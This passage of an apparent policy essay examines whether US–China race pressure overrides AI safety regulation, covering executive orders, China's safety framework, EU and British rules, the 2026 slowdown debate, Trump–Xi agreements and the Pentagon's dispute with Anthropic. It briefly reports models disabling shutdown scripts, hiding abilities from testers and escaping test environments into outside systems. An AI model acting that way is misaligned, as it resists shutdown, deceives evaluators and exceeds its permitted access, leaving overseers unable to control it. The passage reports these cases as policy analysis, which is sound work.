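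The plainest official statement about risk appetite came from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in an order to bring AI into more military systems. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote him as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.) The statement is consistent with the view that race pressure overrides caution, but it concerned military systems, and Hegseth did not indicate how much risk would be too much.

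In 2026 Trump's policy moved back towards oversight. On 2 June he signed an order asking developers of the most advanced models to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, up to 30 days' access before release. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, the order forbids mandatory licensing, and a classified benchmarking process will decide which models it covers. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls it the furthest the federal government has gone into the AI market. That is debatable, because companies can decline, whereas Biden's order was compulsory, though it required only information and not access to the models themselves.

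On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a White House accord. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws.

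Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country in the lead and is also charged with protecting Americans' interests. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

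Congress and the states have resisted parts of this programme. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In September California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Trump responded in December with an order against state AI laws, which WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among his policies. Such an order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal them.

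Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence.

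None of these is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI did not seem to have decided many votes. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### Chinese policy

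China's Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the Chinese public must keep illegal content out of it, including anything that incites people to subvert state power. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

The draft regulators published in April was stricter. It required outputs to be true and accurate, while the final version asks companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The final version also exempts models not offered to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system and use it internally without breaking these rules.

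China regulated chatbots more heavily than the United States did in 2023, but the main purpose of its rules is to protect the Communist Party's control of information. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how much risk of catastrophe China's leaders would accept.

After 2023 the Chinese government put more effort into promoting AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. In *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), a vice-minister of industry said that companies were using AI at every stage from research to maintenance.

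The AI law then returned to China's legislative agenda. Sina's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported in July that the state planning agency would speed it up, and Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said much the same on 3 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes the planned legislation as covering AI's full life cycle. In Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), however, Wang applies "full life cycle" to safety standards and ethical norms that would accompany new legislation, so the law itself could be narrower.

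China's most detailed treatment of catastrophic risk is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, prepared it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Version 2.0 already included the risk of losing control, as Sheehan and Singer noted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), although Thorbecke writes that version 3.0 added it.

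Version 3.0 is more specific about the danger. Its preface warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, or making itself better, and that humans might become unable to predict and control its development. One passage describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American AI safety organisation's collection of official statements, quotes Xi Jinping's appeal at the 2026 World AI Forum to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to agree on a global governance framework. Xi also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in a passage that appears almost word for word in TC260's principle on loss of control. In a party-state, a leader's concern can become official guidance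 within months without a vote, and that guidance could presumably be dropped just as quickly if the leader lost interest.

The framework, which is not binding, also makes promoting innovation its "first priority". In state television's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies. It is less clear how well regulators can measure companies against it. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests of models' guardrails and of contaminated training data.

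### What the rules require

| | United States | China | Alike by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Federal: up to 30 days' early access (voluntary). California: a published safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model (binding) | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence opinion (binding). Measures against misuse and loss of control (guidance) | Partly. Neither national government makes companies test for loss of control |
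| After release | Federal: audits and board oversight (voluntary). California: report serious incidents, usually within 15 days (binding) | Remove illegal content, correct the model, report to regulators and label AI-generated content (binding). Monitoring and emergency response (guidance) | Partly. The voluntary checks are similar, but China's binding rules mostly concern content |
| Military use | Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, and people must keep "appropriate" judgement over the use of force (Defense Department directive, 2023) | No comparable published rule. A 2021 position paper says that weapons should stay under human control | Unclear, because China publishes so little |

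The two countries' voluntary checks are quite similar. CNR quotes another Chinese official describing a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The White House accord has the first two, but a committee of the company's own board takes the place of the regulator.

A common problem explains this resemblance better than race pressure, which should lead governments to converge on fewer safeguards, whereas in 2026 both added some. The law firm Lewis Brisbois attributes Trump's June order to the arrival of new frontier models, and the order is mostly about cybersecurity. Mascellino links the accord's wording on hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, where models under test reached outside systems. TC260 gives similar examples and credits them to industry reports, so Chinese officials may well have learned from American disclosures.

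Race pressure may still explain why so many of these rules are voluntary, but so may company lobbying in the United States and China's desire to use AI to raise economic growth.

### Two presidents and one rival

Biden and Trump both faced competition from China but chose different AI policies. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that shocked American investors, that same day. R1 could be taken as a sign that the Chinese threat had grown, but the repeal had been promised six months earlier. The platform said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and that passage did not mention China.

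Party is therefore the best explanation for the repeal, which makes it evidence against override, though not evidence that regime type matters.

When Trump changed course in 2026, he was still president, his party still controlled Congress and China was still the rival, so party and leader can't explain the change. The models, however, had become able to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, which gave a government with no interest in Biden's rules its own reason to see the models before release.

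The June order is also a rare indication of how much caution race pressure might remove. Trump had postponed signing an earlier version. techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), an aggregator page, says he worried that it could "get in the way" of competing with China. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access, while the final order gave it 30.

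If fear of China caused the cut, it shortened the check by two-thirds but left the rest of the policy in place. But companies also disliked the draft. According to a comment quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was responsible for the delay but ultimately lost, because Trump signed "practically the same document". Industry and Sacks may have wanted a shorter check whether or not China was close behind. Early access also slows a company in a race less than it seems to, because the company can use its new model internally while the government examines it.

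China had no change of ruling party in these years, yet its policy followed a similar course to that of the United States, from new controls in 2023 to promotion in 2025 and more concern about safety in 2026. Chinese policy changed less, however, because China kept its 2023 measures throughout. In September 2025, a month after the "AI Plus" plan, it also issued Framework 2.0 and began requiring labels on AI-generated content. One-party rule may have made Chinese policy steadier, though three years is a short time to judge by.

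Thorbecke suggests another motive that comes from the regime. The Chinese Communist Party is obsessed with control, so it has little reason to tolerate autonomous machines that could threaten its rule. The Soviet party kept nuclear warheads away from its own officers for a similar reason.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union and Britain are democracies with less at stake in the AI race, since neither has a leading frontier AI company of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American firm.) If race pressure holds regulation back, both should have regulated more than the United States.

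The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. A code of practice that helps companies comply lists loss of control among the risks they should assess.

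But the EU also retreated. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, by up to 16 months. The postponement did not cover the duties for the most powerful models.

Britain has done much less. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill to do so by December 2026. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come first.

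| | Stake in the frontier contest | Regime | National or EU-wide binding rules on the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Democracy | None |
| China | High | Party-state | Only for public services, and mostly on content |
| European Union | Lower | Democracies | Testing, risk reduction and incident reporting |
| Britain | Lower | Democracy | None |

Neither race pressure nor regime type fully explains how AI rules differ among the United States, China, the EU and Britain. The United States and the EU have similar regimes but very different rules, which fits the view that race pressure matters. But Britain has about as little at stake in the race as the EU, and it has no more binding regulation than the United States.

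Even the EU's strictness may not reflect a lower appetite for risk. Most of the companies its model rules affect are foreign, so Europe gives up little by being strict with them. It might be less strict if it had a frontier company to protect.

Countries that aren't close to winning the AI race loosened or delayed rules at about the same time as the United States did, so fear of a military rival can't fully explain the retreat from regulation. Europe worried about slow growth, and Britain wanted American investment. The United States also pressed other governments to regulate less. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned them that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Holzinger and Knill treat such pressure from a powerful outsider as a cause of convergence distinct from competition.

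### Whether there is a race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls dismantling oversight in the name of rivalry "Regulation Sacrifice." Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are competing, and argues that deregulation would help either country win only if a technological lead lasts, regulation seriously slows companies, and racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

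Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On the first, the measured gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a small difference in test scores can mean several months of work, and the leading Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. On the second, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, where a review found generally small effects on competitiveness. A company that must wait for safety tests before releasing a model loses time directly, whereas a factory can keep producing while it installs a filter.

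Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, also law professors, object to the word "race", arguing that AI has no finish line. Speeding up also doesn't reliably widen a lead, because competitors can see from a leader's success which approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Companies can also train models on a rival's outputs, and Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this.

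In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh questions whether China is racing to superintelligence at all, and argues that American companies and officials have promoted the idea well beyond the evidence. China's "AI Plus" plan supports his view, since its targets are for how widely people use AI. By contrast, *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes governments and companies as racing for supremacy without a clear vision of what winning would mean.

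Arbel and Tokson recognise that some technological leads last. A few countries have kept leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making equipment for decades, because those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. Recursive self-improvement could also produce a lasting lead in AI, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it, and rivals to catch up once their own systems start improving themselves.

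That reply may not be enough, because even a short lead can matter if progress is fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country is six months ahead and that AI capability doubles every three months in both. The leader's systems are then four times as capable as the follower's ($2^{6/3} = 4$). If capability doubles every month instead, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable ($2^6 = 64$), and a one-month pause by the leader for safety tests halves that advantage. In either case the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months, so the importance of the lead depends on what the leader can do in that time.

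The case against the race is strong for today's commercial products but weaker for self-improving AI. Loss of control is also most likely with self-improving AI, so race pressure could be strongest when caution is most valuable.

### If the belief is mistaken

Even a mistaken belief in a race creates race pressure, and Arbel and Tokson think the belief can also be self-fulfilling. They describe a manufactured security dilemma, in which each side's response becomes evidence that the race was real.

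There are signs of race pressure in the AI safety framework issued by TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Among the risks to AI, it lists countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. It names no country, but the United States is the obvious one. Chinese officials now count American measures meant to keep China behind among the dangers they plan for.

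It is harder to tell whether American officials sincerely believe in the race. Deregulation doesn't help settle this, because companies want it whether or not there is a race. Policies that hurt American companies are better evidence, but the record on those is mixed. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the chip designer Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue for the US government, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the two countries are racing for global dominance.

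The chip rule of 19 November 2026 supports the opposite conclusion. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for their advanced chips, even if they are outside China. The rule costs American suppliers some business, so lobbying is a less likely explanation.

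Chip controls let a government respond to race pressure without dropping any safeguards, since they slow the rival instead of speeding up domestic companies. But they could also lead the rival to take more risks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that falls far enough behind a hostile leader may gamble on technology it doesn't understand.

Officials can correct some mistaken beliefs about AI more easily than their predecessors could correct the belief in a missile gap. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American testers can measure how capable they are without aerial reconnaissance. Intentions are much harder to judge. Xi warns about loss of control, but according to Thorbecke, other Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, so suspicious readers in Washington can choose which view to take as China's.

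The United States might not restore its AI rules even if it concluded that China was not racing. The companies that benefit from light regulation would still want it, and Congress would have to pass a law over their objections. Kennedy kept building missiles after McNamara, his defense secretary, had said there was no missile gap with the Soviet Union.

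## The slowdown debate and the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

In the second half of 2026, people who build frontier AI publicly asked for a slower pace, and the US and Chinese governments had to respond. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called on the US government to back an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) puts the number of signatures at nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The employees asked for the means to slow down, including ways to check that others had done so, rather than for an immediate slowdown.

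Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a slowdown on the weekend of 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views. Amodei suggested placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access to unreleased models, logs and internal messages. But he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while keeping American companies ahead of China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China.

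In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Amodei's plan treats the American lead as time that companies can use for safety work. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep working at the same speed, a 90-day wait that stopped all American progress would use up half the lead, and a second would use up the rest. Chip controls slow Chinese developers and so give American companies more time. This is why Amodei asks for caution and chip controls together, and why Chinese readers could see the plan as an attempt to hold their country back.

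### The American replies

Trump replied on 13 September that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said two days later that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but he too stressed staying ahead. (Chen and Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected these remarks from Reuters and Axios for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.)

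Trump and Johnson cited China, but they also gave reasons for opposing a slowdown that would apply even without a rival. Trump said that the disasters critics warned about would not happen, and Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, raised another objection that doesn't depend on China when he dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape for their own benefit, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

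Both Trump and Johnson accepted the need for "guardrails", but neither said how much speed he would give up for them. Their remarks therefore show that they care about the lead, but provide very little evidence of how much danger they would accept to keep it.

### The Chinese replies

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. In the remarks that *Global Times* printed, Guo attacked the Americans' attitude but did not say what China would do if the United States slowed first. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, nonetheless reads Guo's statement as a rejection of slowing down.

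The experts *Global Times* interviewed were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, so these interviews are better evidence of what the party is happy to print than of what Chinese experts think in private.

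Xin has a point, since Amodei said openly that he wanted to preserve the American lead. However, Qi's experts describe both calling for a slowdown and refusing one as containment. Asia Times (2026) found that in July Chinese state media and commentators similarly attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing its lead. If every American position counts as containment, Beijing can't use the idea to tell a serious offer from a manoeuvre.

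China may object because it is behind rather than because it is a party-state. If both sides stop, the gap between them stays the same, which suits whichever side is ahead. If Chinese companies had been six months ahead and had proposed a slowdown, I suspect many American officials would have called it a trick. Singer thinks China's position may well change once its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

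### Beijing and Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May seems to have produced little on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the two sides discussed AI only lightly and that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned their technology competition. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the newly announced dialogue channels uncertain. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more positive and credits the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

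The next meeting had a more definite result. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. It added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

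The White House did not define an incident for the purposes of the US–China incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The channel could still be useful. Suppose an American model broke out of a test and into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack, and a quick call could correct them. This scenario is plausible because Anthropic had disclosed on 9 September that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during testing. But a call helps only if the government responsible knows what happened and is willing to admit it. The Soviet government hid the Baikonur disaster for 29 years, and if China's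 government were as secretive about AI accidents, most of the accidents reported through the channel would be American. Regime type could therefore affect how well an agreement works even when both regimes want it.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. The Chinese accounts of both autumn meetings differ noticeably from the American ones.

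| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September: incidents | The two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue | Foreign Minister Wang Yi: the two leaders will make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent misuse |
| Washington, September: terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Wang said "artificial intelligence" |
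| Shenzhen, November: military use | Humans must be involved, and AI must not act alone in major military actions | Xi: the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), which reports Wang's briefing, does not mention the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to the channel, so Wang may simply have left it out.

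The gap is wider for Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control, but not that the two leaders agreed on it. Neither this article nor Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report mentions military AI.

The agreement on terminology offers a small test of how far to trust one side's account. Adopting a new name is easy, but in Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen, Xi still speaks of "artificial intelligence" and only Trump speaks of "super intelligence", as an area where the two countries could cooperate. The Chinese may have agreed to use the term only in joint meetings, or the White House may have overstated what they accepted. Bessent could have overstated the military agreement in the same way.

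Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A rule covering any decision would prevent a ship's automatic defences from shooting down an incoming missile until a person approved, while a rule covering only major operations probably would not. An officer who approves an attack and then lets an AI system choose every target is also "involved", in a sense. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

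Xi had reached a narrower agreement with President Biden in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that commitment in their summaries of the meeting. Biden and Trump disagreed sharply about regulating AI at home, so a similar outcome under both suggests that military agreements of this kind do not depend much on which American party is in power.

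### How far to trust stated reasons

An official who says that slowing down would let China win may be stating a real motive or using a convenient argument for a policy they would prefer anyway. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that people explain their conduct with whatever motives their audience accepts. On this view, the popularity of the China argument in Washington is good evidence that American politicians and voters find it persuasive, but much weaker evidence of what motivates the people who use it.

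Mentioning China is only weak evidence that an official is sincere, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think an official is equally likely to be sincere or to be using China as an excuse. Suppose also that a sincere official would mention China 90% of the time, and one looking for an excuse would do so 80% of the time because the argument works. Hearing the official mention China should then raise your estimate of sincerity only from 50% to about 53%.

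A better test is whether the official's position changes when the rival slows down or offers terms. Suppose a sincere official would soften in response to a credible Chinese offer 60% of the time, and an insincere one 10% of the time. If the official softens, your estimate of the probability that they are sincere should rise from 50% to about 86%. If they don't, it should fall only to about 31%, because a sincere official might suspect China of planning to cheat.

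This test has not yet happened, because China has neither slowed down nor publicly offered to do so in return for American restraint. Bessent was still insisting on the American lead the day after the Shenzhen meeting, but the terms he described there had nothing to do with the pace of development, so he had no reason to change his mind.

Comments by the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, offer a hint of how some Americans would respond. He supports talks with China but wrote in September that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A mutual slowdown would need common rules and a way to check compliance, so Kratsios might reject the kind of deal that would remove the fear of losing to China. If he did, that fear would not be his main reason for opposing a slowdown.

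Amodei, by contrast, has tied his position to China's conduct. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. This doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since rules and chip controls could also help Anthropic. A similar test could help show whether Beijing's position depends on American conduct. If the United States slowed down and relaxed its chip controls, and Chinese officials still rejected a slowdown as containment, they would probably have had other reasons for rejecting it.

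### Agreement between unlike regimes

A democracy and a party-state agreed on something to do with AI in 2026, perhaps because both want to avoid a catastrophe, or perhaps only because the terms set neither of them back in the race.

The second explanation fits the published terms better. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne reported that three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. An incident channel does not delay any model, and neither government has shown any wish to let software start a war on its own.

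Even a sincere agreement could rest on different motives. A ruling party that fears its own officers has a special reason to forbid weapons that act without orders, while American officials may worry more about accidents and escalation. Agreement on terms that require so little of either side therefore doesn't show whether race pressure has erased the difference between the regimes.

The military agreement may become harder to keep, however. If AI systems come to fight much faster than people can follow, the side that waits for a human decision could lose a battle as a result. A government that still waited would be accepting a disadvantage to reduce a shared danger. That would be evidence that race pressure does not override regime-type differences, especially if the other government stopped waiting under the same pressure.

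If both governments required a delay in AI development like Amodei's 60 to 90 days, each would immediately risk falling behind if the other cheated. That makes the verification tools in the employees' letter important, but Singer describes the science behind them as "nascent". Until such tools exist, either government could refuse a mutual delay because it wanted to race or because it couldn't tell whether its rival had stopped, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

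## Company competition and state direction as sources of pressure

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI in the United States and China. A government's fear of its rival can therefore shorten safety tests only if it influences the managers who schedule them. Those managers also answer to investors, customers and staff, and they would hurry to beat other companies even if the two governments were on good terms.

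### Money and researchers in the United States

American developers commit large sums before they know what their next model will earn. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) lists some of Anthropic's deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX. If Anthropic held back a finished model for 90 days, it would owe SpaceX about $3.75 billion over that period. It could use the computers for other work, but the new model would earn no revenue until its release.

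The same article argues that Amodei's September call for a slowdown served Anthropic's plans to sell shares, which had become public the day before. Zhang Xiaorong, a Beijing technology analyst, suggested that the call could make weak revenue growth look like responsible leadership. A party newspaper has its own reasons to favour this reading. Investors also usually pay for growth, so calling for an industry slowdown is a risky way to sell shares. Still, the *Wall Street Journal* pointed out that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. That could be hypocrisy, or Anthropic could want everyone to slow down but be afraid to go first.

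Companies also compete for a small number of researchers. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Many of these researchers want to work on the newest models, so a company that pauses may lose them. But some leave because a company is moving too fast. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

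### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government contracts give Washington a more direct way to pressure a company. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either prohibited use, so the immediate dispute was whether a supplier could set limits at all.

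On 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede", as Fortune reported. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. OpenAI said its agreement included similar principles on surveillance and the use of force. Even so, competition between American companies made the government's pressure more effective, because the Pentagon could more easily do without one supplier when another was ready.

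Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which disagreed:

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation lawful? | No, under one law | Yes, under the other law, by two judges to one |
| What else the ruling did | Blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Kept Anthropic off military contracts |

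In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". In Washington, the appeals court majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many safety limits might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes the dissent and the company's October petition for a rehearing.

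Both sides of the dispute appealed to foreign threats. Amodei's statement supported using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and Hegseth had already argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. But a defence ministry would want unrestricted tools whichever enemy it faced, and few customers want a supplier to restrict how they use a product. The dispute is therefore better evidence of the government's power over companies than of race pressure.

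It also weakened a safeguard by limiting a company's freedom to withdraw a model in which it discovers a dangerous fault. A presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin. American officers had resisted locks on nuclear weapons out of a similar fear that the locks might stop a weapon from working in a war.

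### Competitors and officials in China

*China's AI Landscape*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes that private companies rather than the state drive AI development in China. DeepSeek's R1 put pressure on other Chinese companies as well as American ones. Nine days after R1 came out, on the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, Alibaba released a new model and said it outperformed an earlier DeepSeek model.

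The competition also changed how Chinese companies release models. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, Baidu had kept its models closed but began publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of some of its best ones. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* reports that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example for their preference for open models. Rivalry inside China thus encouraged a kind of release that is hard to reverse, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

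Chinese developers increasingly have outside investors too. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek, which began as a hedge fund's project, was raising at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

The state supplies some of Chinese AI companies' funding. ChinaTalk describes local governments competing to attract them. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu. City officials who have backed a local company want it to succeed, and may not want regulators in Beijing to slow it down.

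Beijing's most visible influence is over what models say. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains how companies combine training with keyword filters to keep answers close to the government's preferred values. The state also holds small stakes in important companies. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a board seat.

Chinese officials sometimes steer development itself. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. Training kept running into technical problems, which delayed the release and led DeepSeek to go back to Nvidia chips for training. The officials probably acted because of the rivalry with the United States, since China wanted to depend less on American chips, but their pressure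 slowed the company down.

### What companies tell the public

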